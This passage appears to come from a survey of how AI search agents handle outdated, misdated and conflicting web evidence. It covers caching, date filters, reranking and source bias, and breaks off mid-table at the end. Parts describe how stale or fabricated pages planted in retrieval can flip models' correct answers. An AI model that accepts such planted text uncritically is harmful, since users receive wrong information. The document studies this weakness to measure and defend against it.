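A developer has more control. Anthropic's latest fetch tool has a setting that turns off cached copies. Adding a random item to the end of a web address also made all three services treat it as a new page and fetch it. A live fetch may still miss the information the agent needs, because none of the three read text that a page adds with JavaScript, the programming language that runs in a visitor's browser. If the ferry operator displays its fare table this way, the fetched page will contain no prices.

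### Why old pages can outrank new ones, and the reverse

An agent may miss a current page even when the index contains it. Search engines rank pages partly by the links that point to them, and older pages have had more time to collect links. A popular travel guide from 2023 may therefore outrank a ferry operator's new fare notice, especially if the query contains the old fare or the wrong year.

Some search systems have a language model reorder, or rerank, the results, which can introduce the opposite error. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then rank them again with false publication dates added. The first-place passage was dated 1926, and each passage below it was dated one year later than the one above, up to 2025 for the last.

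The average date of the top ten passages moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. This is small compared with the 90 years that ranking by date alone would have produced. Even this may be an overestimate, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling that brought in other passages would have made it look newer. But some passages moved a long way, in one case by 95 places.

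In a second test, Fang and colleagues used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They gave the passage a model preferred a date in 1980 and the other a date in 2025. Models reversed their preference in up to 25% of pairs on average. Larger models were generally less affected in the ranking test. The results show that a date alone can change a ranking, but all seven models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the results don't establish how much dates affect current agents.

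### What a page's date means

A web page may show its publication date, the date of its last update, both or neither. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares the sources used by Google and AI answer engines, describes a typical way to extract a date. A program searches the page's metadata, its structured data for search engines, its time tags and its visible text. If it finds several dates, it uses the publication date over the update date, and if it finds none, it marks the page as undated.

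Under this rule, a fares page published in 2019 and corrected last week counts as seven years old. Preferring the update date would fix that case, but as Fang and colleagues point out, most updates are minor, and correcting a typing error can reset the "last updated" date without anyone checking the facts.

An agent may also not see a date that the page provides. Many pages put their dates in JSON-LD, a format for structured data that browsers do not display. Chen and colleagues found that the page-opening tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned nothing from JSON-LD blocks, probably because the tools remove all script sections before the model reads the page. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked used JSON-LD.

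Search results sometimes include a date. Davenport (2026), in *How to parse dates and times from Google Search results*, explains that Google usually shows recent dates as inexact relative times, such as "3 days ago". At 4:50 pm, "5 hours ago" can mean 12:08 pm. A developer who stores these results also has to store the time of the search, because the relative dates are meaningless without it.

### Date filters

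Many search engines let users limit results to a range of dates, but these filters have long been unreliable. *Date-restricted queries in web search engines* (Lewandowski, 2004) found that they did not work properly on Google, Yahoo or Teoma.

The best recent evidence comes from forecasting research. To test a forecasting system on events that have already happened, researchers have to hide everything published after the date of the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether date filters achieve this. For each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the team searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before the question opened. They then used a language model to check the more than 73,000 pages returned for later information.

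| Measure | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page that strongly suggested the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page that directly revealed the outcome | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The exact percentages are uncertain, since the model gave the same score as human annotators on only 76.1% of a sample of 134 pages. But most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so the general finding is fairly secure. The problem was worse for earlier date limits, probably because the pages had had more time to change. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained information from after the limit when it was in 2021, compared with 26.6% when it was in 2025.

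El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways later information got past the filters. The examples in the table come from searches limited to dates before late 2021.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone updated the page | A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023 |
| The page displayed newer links | A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023 |
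| An omission revealed the outcome | A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war |
| The page gave a wrong date | A page marked as last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 |

The ranking can also reflect later events, even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date.

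An ordinary search agent instead needs to exclude old information. El Lahib and colleagues did not test this, but the same faults should cause trouble here too. A filter for the past month could remove the ferry operator's page because it first appeared in 2019, and keep the travel guide because its layout changed last week.

#### Agents with date-limited search

Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested how the dates of the pages an agent can search affect its work. They removed half or three-quarters of the words from the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs, then asked agents to fill the gaps using Google. The search tool covered only pages from up to three years before the paper's publication, up to its publication, or up to three years after. The researchers scored each completed abstract on its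 similarity to the original, with 1 for an exact match.

The agents' scores varied with the search dates, but less so for more capable models such as GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5-turbo. When a search found little, the agents fell back on the model's own knowledge. GPT-4o depended less on the dates probably because it could fill more of the gaps this way.

In another test, the agents had to choose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default, they chose the most recent one. Instructions to reason step by step led them to try other years. For papers published in 2015 with half their words missing, the instructions raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 0.783 to 0.859 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.794 to 0.607.

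This experiment is better evidence that search dates matter than of how much they matter. The models probably saw famous papers in training, which would hide some of the effect of a poor search. The researchers also relied on Google's date settings to restrict some agents to older pages, so some later information may have got through.

#### Checking the content as well

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that searches with Brave, whose date filter Murphy found quite reliable. Murphy also briefly tried Perplexity, AskNews, Exa, Serper and Tavily, but rejected them all because each had at least one of three problems: unreliable or missing date filters, results with only snippets, or high cost. Murphy does not say which tool had which problem or give error rates for them.

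After Brave had filtered the results by date, a small language model read each one and removed any whose content came from after the date limit. A different model then audited 2,272 results, including those the first model had removed, and judged that 341 of them (15%) contained information from after the limit. The first model had removed 320 of these. The other 21 reached the agent and made up about 1.5% of the results it saw.

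The check also removed 577 results that the auditing model considered acceptable, almost 30% of all such results. In one case, it rejected a page about the usual June weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. Even a small remaining error rate can affect many questions, since an agent reads many results for each one. Of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web, 14 had at least one result with later information.

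These figures depend on the judgement of a second model, but another team obtained a similar result with human checks. *OracleProto* (2026) also filters search results by content. An audit of 10,000 results that had passed its filter found later information in 1.37% of them. Human reviewers confirmed all of these cases and found no missed cases in a sample of 1,000 other results.

A search agent can use the same idea to estimate a page's age from its text. A page must have been written or edited after the latest event it reports, whatever date it displays. But a page that mentions no recent events may still be new.

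### Matching recency to the fact

Facts that change faster need more recent evidence. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) provides a rough guide to how recent. The researchers ran searches for questions in five categories and fetched the top pages again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They used the changes to estimate each category's half-life, the time after which half the pages would have changed.

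Under the same random model, a copy of age *t* still matches a page with half-life *h* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). For this probability to be at least 90%, the copy can be no older than about 0.15*h*. The last column of the table applies this rule.

| Category of question | Half-life of the pages | Oldest copy with a 90% chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 days | 3.3 days |
| Slow | 16 days | 2.4 days |
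| Medium | 15 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Fast | 3 hours | 27 minutes |
| Real-time | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |

These limits are generally cautious, because the researchers counted any edit to a page's main text as a change. A page about a timeless fact may still change every few weeks. The longest and shortest half-lives are also the least certain, since no check came sooner than an hour or later than a week.

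Even so, the table shows where cached pages are too old. Chen and colleagues measured a typical delay of eleven hours for Anthropic, and a copy that old has only a 60% chance of matching the current version of a page in the medium category. Even OpenAI's typical delay of one hour is too long for pages in the fast category.

An agent could apply this as follows:

1. Estimate how often the fact changes, and whether it changes on known dates. A ferry fare may last a year, but a rise announced for 1 November makes any copy from October suspect.
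2. Set a maximum age for the evidence, and make it shorter if a wrong answer would be costly.
3. Find out when the service copied the page. If it does not report this, open the page, and force a live fetch if the service's usual delay exceeds the limit.
4. For a value that changes within minutes, such as a share price, use a live data feed instead of a web search.
5. Look in the text for the period to which the fact applies and for the latest event mentioned. Do not rely on a "last updated" date alone.
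6. If no source meets the limit, give the answer with the date to which the evidence applies.

If the ferry operator's site were down on 10 November, for example, the agent could still say that the operator had announced a fare of $92 starting 1 November, and add that it could not confirm the current price.

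## Choosing between outdated and current evidence

An agent that finds a current page may still give an outdated answer, because the same search often returns outdated pages too. The agent in the PayPal example confirmed an outdated claim without opening any page. Walters and colleagues tested how often this kind of error occurs when a page with the right answer is definitely available.

### Answering from snippets

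To compare models on equal terms, the researchers saved ten Brave search results for 223 of their 225 changed facts. If the page with the current answer was not in the top ten, they inserted it. They then gave the same results to GPT-5.6 Luna and five open-weight models, one of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of seven configurations. Each could open the listed pages.

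Search raised every configuration's accuracy in judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. But the share of runs in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. The table shows how errors varied with how much the model read.

| Error | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
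| Citation to a page that contradicts the answer | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The gap was widest for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 2.1% (1 of 48) of those that cited a page the model had opened. Snippets gave the player's new club for 72% of the sports facts and the old club for 70%, so a model that read only snippets often saw both.

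When a model gave an outdated answer and cited a source, the source usually contradicted the answer. On open questions that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers contradicted them, compared with only 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. A user who followed the link would therefore usually have discovered the mistake.

The table does not prove that opening pages prevents errors. Qwen3-8b opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate on open questions, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. A more direct test used the 50 outdated claims about sport mentioned earlier, each naming an athlete's former club. The next table shows how often gemma-4-31b and two other models accepted these claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

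| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page almost eliminated the error in two models and halved it in the third. Qwen3-8b accepted far more false claims with search results than with no evidence. But every claim in this test was false, so with no evidence, a model would have looked accurate if it rejected whatever it could not check.

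Most of the prompts required a final line giving the answer in a fixed form. In a separate test without search, this requirement reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points, so errors may be more common in ordinary conversation.

### How the old answer wins inside the model

Qwen3-8b accepted eight false claims even with the right page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations to find out why. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each revising the previous layer's result. Techniques called lenses convert the result at any layer into scores for possible next words, which show which answer would score highest if the model stopped there.

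The researchers gave three models a fact sheet that named a player's old club and asked for the current one. They then added the player's Wikipedia page, which named the new club, and asked again. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the page raised Barcelona's score in one late layer of qwen3-8b by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96. Qwen3-8b correctly answered Barcelona, but gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

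The table shows the effect of adding the page, averaged over the last third of the layers and measured by one of the two lenses. The models' scales differ, so the scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change in new club's score | Change in old club's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
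| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

Even when the models answered with the old club, the page had made the new club more likely, but it had not lowered the old club's likelihood enough. In qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club was typically ahead at first and fell behind in the final layers. In gemma-4-31b, the old club took the lead first and kept it.

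The experiment shows this pattern but not its cause, because the researchers did not alter the model's internal calculations to see whether the answer changed. The fact sheet also put the old club in the prompt, so the new page conflicted with that text as well as with the model's training.

### When outdated text replaces a correct answer

Outdated evidence can also mislead a model that already knows the current answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for 40 years had required judges to defer to government agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

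The researchers asked each question without any documents, then again with a statement of the old guidance and its year, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. On medical questions, this happened to 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

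With that instruction, the rates for four models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% for platform rules and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. A newer and much stronger model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, but only 16 of 79 correct answers in the other three fields.

The figures of 30% and 37% better reflect the models' own judgement, because a model that follows an outdated document when told to is partly obeying the instruction. Still, developers often tell models to rely on retrieved text to prevent made-up answers, and this instruction could make outdated text more harmful. When given an up-to-date document, the models also gave the current answer in 97% to 100% of the cases they had previously got wrong, though that test included the instruction too.

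Unlike in a normal search, each "document" in the test was a single line and nothing contradicted it. An agent with several results has a chance to notice if they conflict.

### Outdated and current text together

Search systems often retrieve both the old and new versions of a fact because the two look almost the same. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, the old and new policies are nearly equally similar to a question about the deadline. The similarity score therefore does little to help the system choose the new policy.

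Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how much outdated evidence harms models' answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. Three models answered 10,000 of these questions. Outdated evidence was worse than no evidence, because the models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated text, but more often said they did not know when it found neither version.

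Adding an outdated passage also made answers worse when the prompt included the current one. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model said it did not know. Every prompt also contained two passages on the same subject that did not help answer the question.

| Evidence | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
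|---|---|---|---|
| Current passage only | 93.0 / 4.3 | 89.4 / 4.9 | 77.2 / 4.1 |
| Both, most relevant first | 80.8 / 14.6 | 68.5 / 19.4 | 53.7 / 19.9 |
| Both, newest first | 88.0 / 9.4 | 68.7 / 24.3 | 40.8 / 35.9 |
| Both, oldest first | 74.4 / 20.1 | 64.2 / 22.6 | 61.7 / 13.4 |

One outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12 to 23 points when the most relevant passage came first. Unhelpful passages had much less effect, even when there were six of them. Llama-3.1-70B's share of correct answers was less than a point lower with six than with two. The models made these mistakes even though the prompt included the current date, each document's date and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

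Models sometimes used passages they had recognised as outdated. Llama-3.1-70B answered 4.2% of questions incorrectly when it correctly identified both the current and the outdated passage, and 35.9% when it identified only the outdated one. In a similar test by Ahmed and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones, so its labels gave little basis for choosing between them.

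All three models in *HoH* are old. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles as the current ones, so the two may be harder to tell apart than the varied pages that a web search returns.

### False and off-scope pages

Outdated pages are only one kind of distractor. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds using TREKBENCH-CTRL, a benchmark from the TREK suite. Each of the benchmark's 144 questions about changing facts comes with a fixed set of documents, so every model sees the same evidence.

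The table gives examples for a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards.

| Distractor | Example |
|---|---|
| Outdated | A page from before February 2024 says that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins |
| Off-scope | A page from 2026 says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Republished | The old page about the tie appears with a date in 2026 |
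| Fabricated | A page from 2026 says that John Hanes holds the record with six wins |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it received only the pages with the right answers. Adding up to 20 outdated pages reduced accuracy by 6.3 points, and adding a mixture of outdated and off-scope pages reduced it by 15.3 points. When republished and fabricated pages made up about half of the added pages, accuracy fell by 27.8 points. The drop grew to 36.8 points when the researchers also hid the web addresses, which had included obviously suspicious ones such as totally-real-news.info.

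The total number of distractors mattered much less. In a smaller test with outdated pages only, GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with five distractors and 57.8% with 20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The two largest losses probably exaggerate the problem in everyday searches and better indicate what might happen if someone deliberately planted false pages. When annotators for another benchmark examined Google results for 458 queries, they found only five cases where false information caused a conflict. The 15.3-point loss comes from real web pages, although the researchers deliberately searched for ones that were easy to confuse with the right answer.

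#### Reliance on dates and addresses

To see what the models relied on, Hu and colleagues swapped details between the correct pages and the distractors without changing the text. Swapping dates with outdated pages reduced accuracy by 7.3 points, while swapping web domains with false pages reduced it by 23.6 points.

The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface signals than on content when evaluating evidence. The results show strong reliance on these signals, but they don't show that it is unreasonable. If two pages contradict each other and neither gives supporting details, a careful human reader would also consider who published them and when. The prompt also included an instruction to use the documents' dates to find the latest value. Relying on these signals is still risky because anyone can change the date on a page, and a trustworthy address does not prove that a page is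 current.

### Different conflicts need different answers

An agent must identify why two sources disagree before choosing between them. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had human experts examine the Google results for those 458 queries and sort them into the categories below.

| Category | Queries | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The Titanic sailed in "April 1912" or on "10 April 1912" | Answer directly |
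| Complementary information | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Sources say that 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure |
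| False information | 5 | One source gives the last day of a television season as its release date | Ignore the false source |

The researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so the numbers do not show how common each category is in ordinary searches.

The ferry fares may differ because one is outdated or because they apply to different passengers. If $80 is last month's adult fare and $92 is today's, the agent should give the newer one. But if $80 is the student fare, both prices are correct, and choosing the newer page would discard a useful answer.

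Search snippets often leave out the detail that explains why they conflict. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a division and the release of a car.

Models often misidentified the category of conflict. The best of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time, and the worst, Qwen2.5-72B, 53.1%. Asking a model to name the category before answering raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 9 percentage points. Supplying the correct category raised it by 24 points, so much of the potential benefit depended on identifying the conflict correctly.

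Naming the category first helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning mostly on disagreements of opinion, where its share of suitable responses rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. For outdated or false information, the share rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%, and even giving the model the correct label raised it only to 80.3%. A common error was to present an old figure as an alternative to the current one. For example, one response said that 258 people had visited the International Space Station as of May 2022 and that other sources reported over 260, although another source gave 279 as of March 2024.

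### Why taking the newest page fails

The simple strategy of always choosing the newest page does well on many benchmarks. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the distractors in *HoH* and a similar benchmark, LongSeal, were older than the page with the correct answer. A system could therefore succeed by comparing dates without understanding the question. On the web, this strategy can fail because a newer page may be about something else, repeat an old claim or have a misleading date.

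Putting the newest passages first can help one model and hurt another. *HoH* reports that this order raised Llama-3.1-70B's share of correct answers from 80.8% to 88.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 53.7% to 40.8%. Qwen did best with the oldest passages first, perhaps because it gave more weight to the passages that came last.

Favoring newer pages in the search itself can also push out useful ones. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with an outdated document in the first five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current, relevant document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

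Ahmed and colleagues tested a gentler version, which scored documents on both relevance and date and gave a small bonus to text presented as replacing earlier guidance. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the method reduced the share of answers that were wrong because of outdated evidence by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in four comparisons, but the share remained between 53% and 61%. The method made little difference without dates and never selected the current document when the dates were incorrect.

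A formula that Hu and colleagues used shows how date ranking can go wrong. It multiplied each document's relevance score by

weight = 2^(−(*t*/365)²),

where *t* is the number of days between the document's date and the end of the year the question is about. The weight is 1/2 for a document one year old, 1/16 at two years and 1/512 at three. A three-year-old page that is still correct would therefore need a relevance score 512 times as high as that of a page published on the last day of the year.

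In the ferry example, the travel guide of 5 November 2026, which lists the old fare, gets a weight of 0.98. The newspaper report from early September, which gives the correct fare, gets about 0.93. Both are recent enough that relevance could still decide the ranking, but the date weights alone would put the guide first.

### Comparing the remedies

#### Opening pages and repeating the question

The most obvious way for an agent to avoid errors from relying on search snippets is to open the page. The tests with Wikipedia pages suggest that this can prevent most errors in some models if the agent opens the right page. It cannot help if the page is outdated.

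An agent may also lose track of the question after reading a long page. Walters and colleagues therefore repeated the full prompt after every page the model opened. They tried this on 157 failed checks that required the model to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the prompt corrected 41 of them (26%), ranging from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b without reasoning to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning.

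The true benefit may be smaller, because some failures might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The rerun also left out checks that models had passed the first time, so it could not show whether repeating the question caused new errors. Still, a developer can easily test the remedy on an existing agent.

#### Filtering and tabulating

Hu and colleagues compared direct answers with three more elaborate methods on TREKBENCH-CTRL. For reranking, they kept only the ten documents that scored highest for relevance and date. For filtering, they told the model to remove irrelevant, superseded or unreliable documents before answering. For tabulating, they told it to list each document's answer and evidence, along with its date and source if available, and then compare the entries.

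The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "False, labelled" means republished and fabricated pages were present and web addresses were visible, while "False, unlabelled" means the addresses were hidden.

| Model and method | Outdated only | Outdated and off-scope | False, labelled | False, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 64.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reranking | 62.5 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
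| GPT-5.4-mini, filtering | 62.5 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, tabulating | 62.5 | 56.9 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | 63.9 | 61.8 | 43.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reranking | 63.2 | 56.3 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, filtering | 64.6 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tabulating | 58.3 | 60.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, direct | 56.8 | 51.4 | 34.8 | 28.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, reranking | 54.9 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
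| GLM-4.7-Flash, filtering | 61.1 | 55.9 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, tabulating | 51.1 | 44.1 | 31.2 | 21.7 |

When false pages were present, filtering improved GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B by 8 to 16 points but made GLM-4.7-Flash 10 to 15 points worse. A filter can do this much harm if it removes the correct page, because the model can then no longer consider it. Without false pages, filtering improved GLM but slightly hurt GPT-5.4-mini. A developer would therefore need to test a filter with the model that will use it and the kinds of pages it is likely to encounter.

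Reranking and tabulating each reduced accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons. Tabulating may fail because short entries omit the context that shows what a claim refers to, or because mistakes in the table carry over into the answer, even though it puts conflicting claims and their dates side by side. With only 144 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

#### Stating when a fact stopped being true

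Models do much better when the evidence includes its expiry date. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals of guidance whose exact timing they could confirm. They showed a model the old guidance with its date and asked the same question twice, once as of a date when the guidance still applied and once as of a later date when it did not. In some versions, they also told the model when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

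The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the model chose the old answer after the guidance had expired than before. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Document date only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The models did poorly with dates alone partly because a document's date doesn't show whether its guidance has been replaced. Guidance from 2015 may still apply ten years later. When an expiry date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates, which the larger models did almost perfectly.

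An organisation can supply this information for its own documents by recording which version replaced which. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks versions this way. On a test of changing documents, VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of questions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

Web pages rarely include the date when they will become outdated, so a search agent usually has to find a second source that reports the change. In the ferry example, the newspaper report provides the missing date, so the agent can check which fare applies on the date in the user's question.

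## Checking which sources the answer rests on

Several pages that agree may all rely on one source. In the ferry example, three travel guides could have copied the fare from the same old price list. The pages an agent finds may also be a skewed sample of the web. Source bias is a systematic tendency to retrieve or cite some kinds of sources more than others, for reasons other than accuracy.

### How a page becomes a citation

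Before an agent cites a page, the search service must have access to it and rank it high enough to return it, and the model must then choose it from the results. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, groups everything that happens before the model's choice under the name exposure, and writes

chance of citation = chance of exposure × chance of citation once exposed.

Suppose the ferry operator's page appears in 40% of an agent's searches about fares, and the agent cites it 75% of the times it appears. The agent then cites the page in 30% of those searches (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30). A travel guide that appears in 90% of the searches and is cited a third of the times it appears also has a 30% citation rate. A developer who counted only citations would see no difference between the two pages. But a better search API could get the operator's page cited far more often, while telling the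 model to trust official sites would help much less.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) measured retrieval and citation separately. They collected daily answers to 651 questions about US home internet providers for 90 days, then sent the same questions to ChatGPT's model through an API that listed the pages it retrieved. The model retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. Every page it cited came from its own search results.

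Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them. Fourteen features of the pages, including length, age and how well the text matched the questions, explained only 2.8%. The test used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and only commercial questions, but a second set of questions about business software gave a similar figure for retrieval (30%).

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

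Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a website they may copy. Compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

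Some of these crawlers only collect training data, so blocking them doesn't necessarily affect search. But Search Engine Journal reports a study by the marketing-software company BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked at least one crawler used for search or live retrieval.

A site that blocks AI crawlers may still appear in AI answers. According to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*, 70.6% of the leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live retrieval crawler still appeared among the AI citations in one dataset. This is a weak test because a site that lost most of its citations would still count if it appeared once.

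*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect in Google's Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, the control that lets a site opt out of use by Gemini. The block does not apply to AI Overviews, but for unclear reasons they also included blocking sites less often than the ordinary results did.

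#### What replaces the blocked pages

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) uses estimates of visits from AI platforms to 8,082 news and media sites. After a site blocked Perplexity's crawler, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46% to 48% relative to sites that had not blocked it.

When outlets blocked Perplexity, most of the displaced visits went to other large outlets. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of similar-sized outlets blocking Perplexity increased the visits it sent to an outlet that remained open by about 52%. The same rise among outlets with similar ratings for factual reporting increased visits by 17%, and among those with similar politics by 4%. A reader who would have reached a blocked national newspaper was therefore more likely to reach another large outlet than a misinformation site. These figures measure clicks, but a platform's citations may have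 changed differently.

An agent can also get a blocked or paywalled story second-hand. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four models with web search about 140 recent Canadian news articles. Answers included at least some of an article's distinctive reporting 64% of the time for paywalled outlets and 70% for free ones. The models had usually found the story in a wire-service copy, on an aggregator or at another outlet, although some cited paywalled pages directly. Only 28% of the answers named a Canadian source in the text, so readers often could not tell who had done the reporting.

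*Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT draws more on GB News and Al Jazeera than on the BBC. GB News is one of seven large publishers that allow all 11 AI crawlers in a survey covered by Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. This is consistent with blocking affecting which sources ChatGPT uses, but a comparison of a few outlets cannot establish the cause.

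### Preferences in ranking and citation

AI search products select sources differently from ordinary search engines, even among sites that allow crawlers. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries in December 2025. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in the ordinary results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were less likely than the ordinary results to cite government and educational sites, and more likely to cite Google's own sites, such as YouTube.

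*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern for health questions. AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than the ordinary results did, and cited government health services and academic health systems less often.

The order of the results also matters. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Higher-ranked pages may be cited more because they are better, so the researchers showed the models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. The order made almost no difference for Gemini's model.

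A model's existing knowledge can influence its choices too. In another test, Chen and Koudas randomly attached brand names to product descriptions and told ChatGPT's model that the names carried no information. One description reached the model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. They also found that 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites that its model recommended for the same question when not searching, compared with 25% for websites it recommended for an unrelated question.

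### Overlap between engines

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two lists of sources with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either. If two engines each cite nine pages and have three in common, the similarity is

3 / (9 + 9 − 3) = 0.20.

The table gives the averages that Grossman and colleagues found. The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 100 queries that they ran twice.

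| Lists compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
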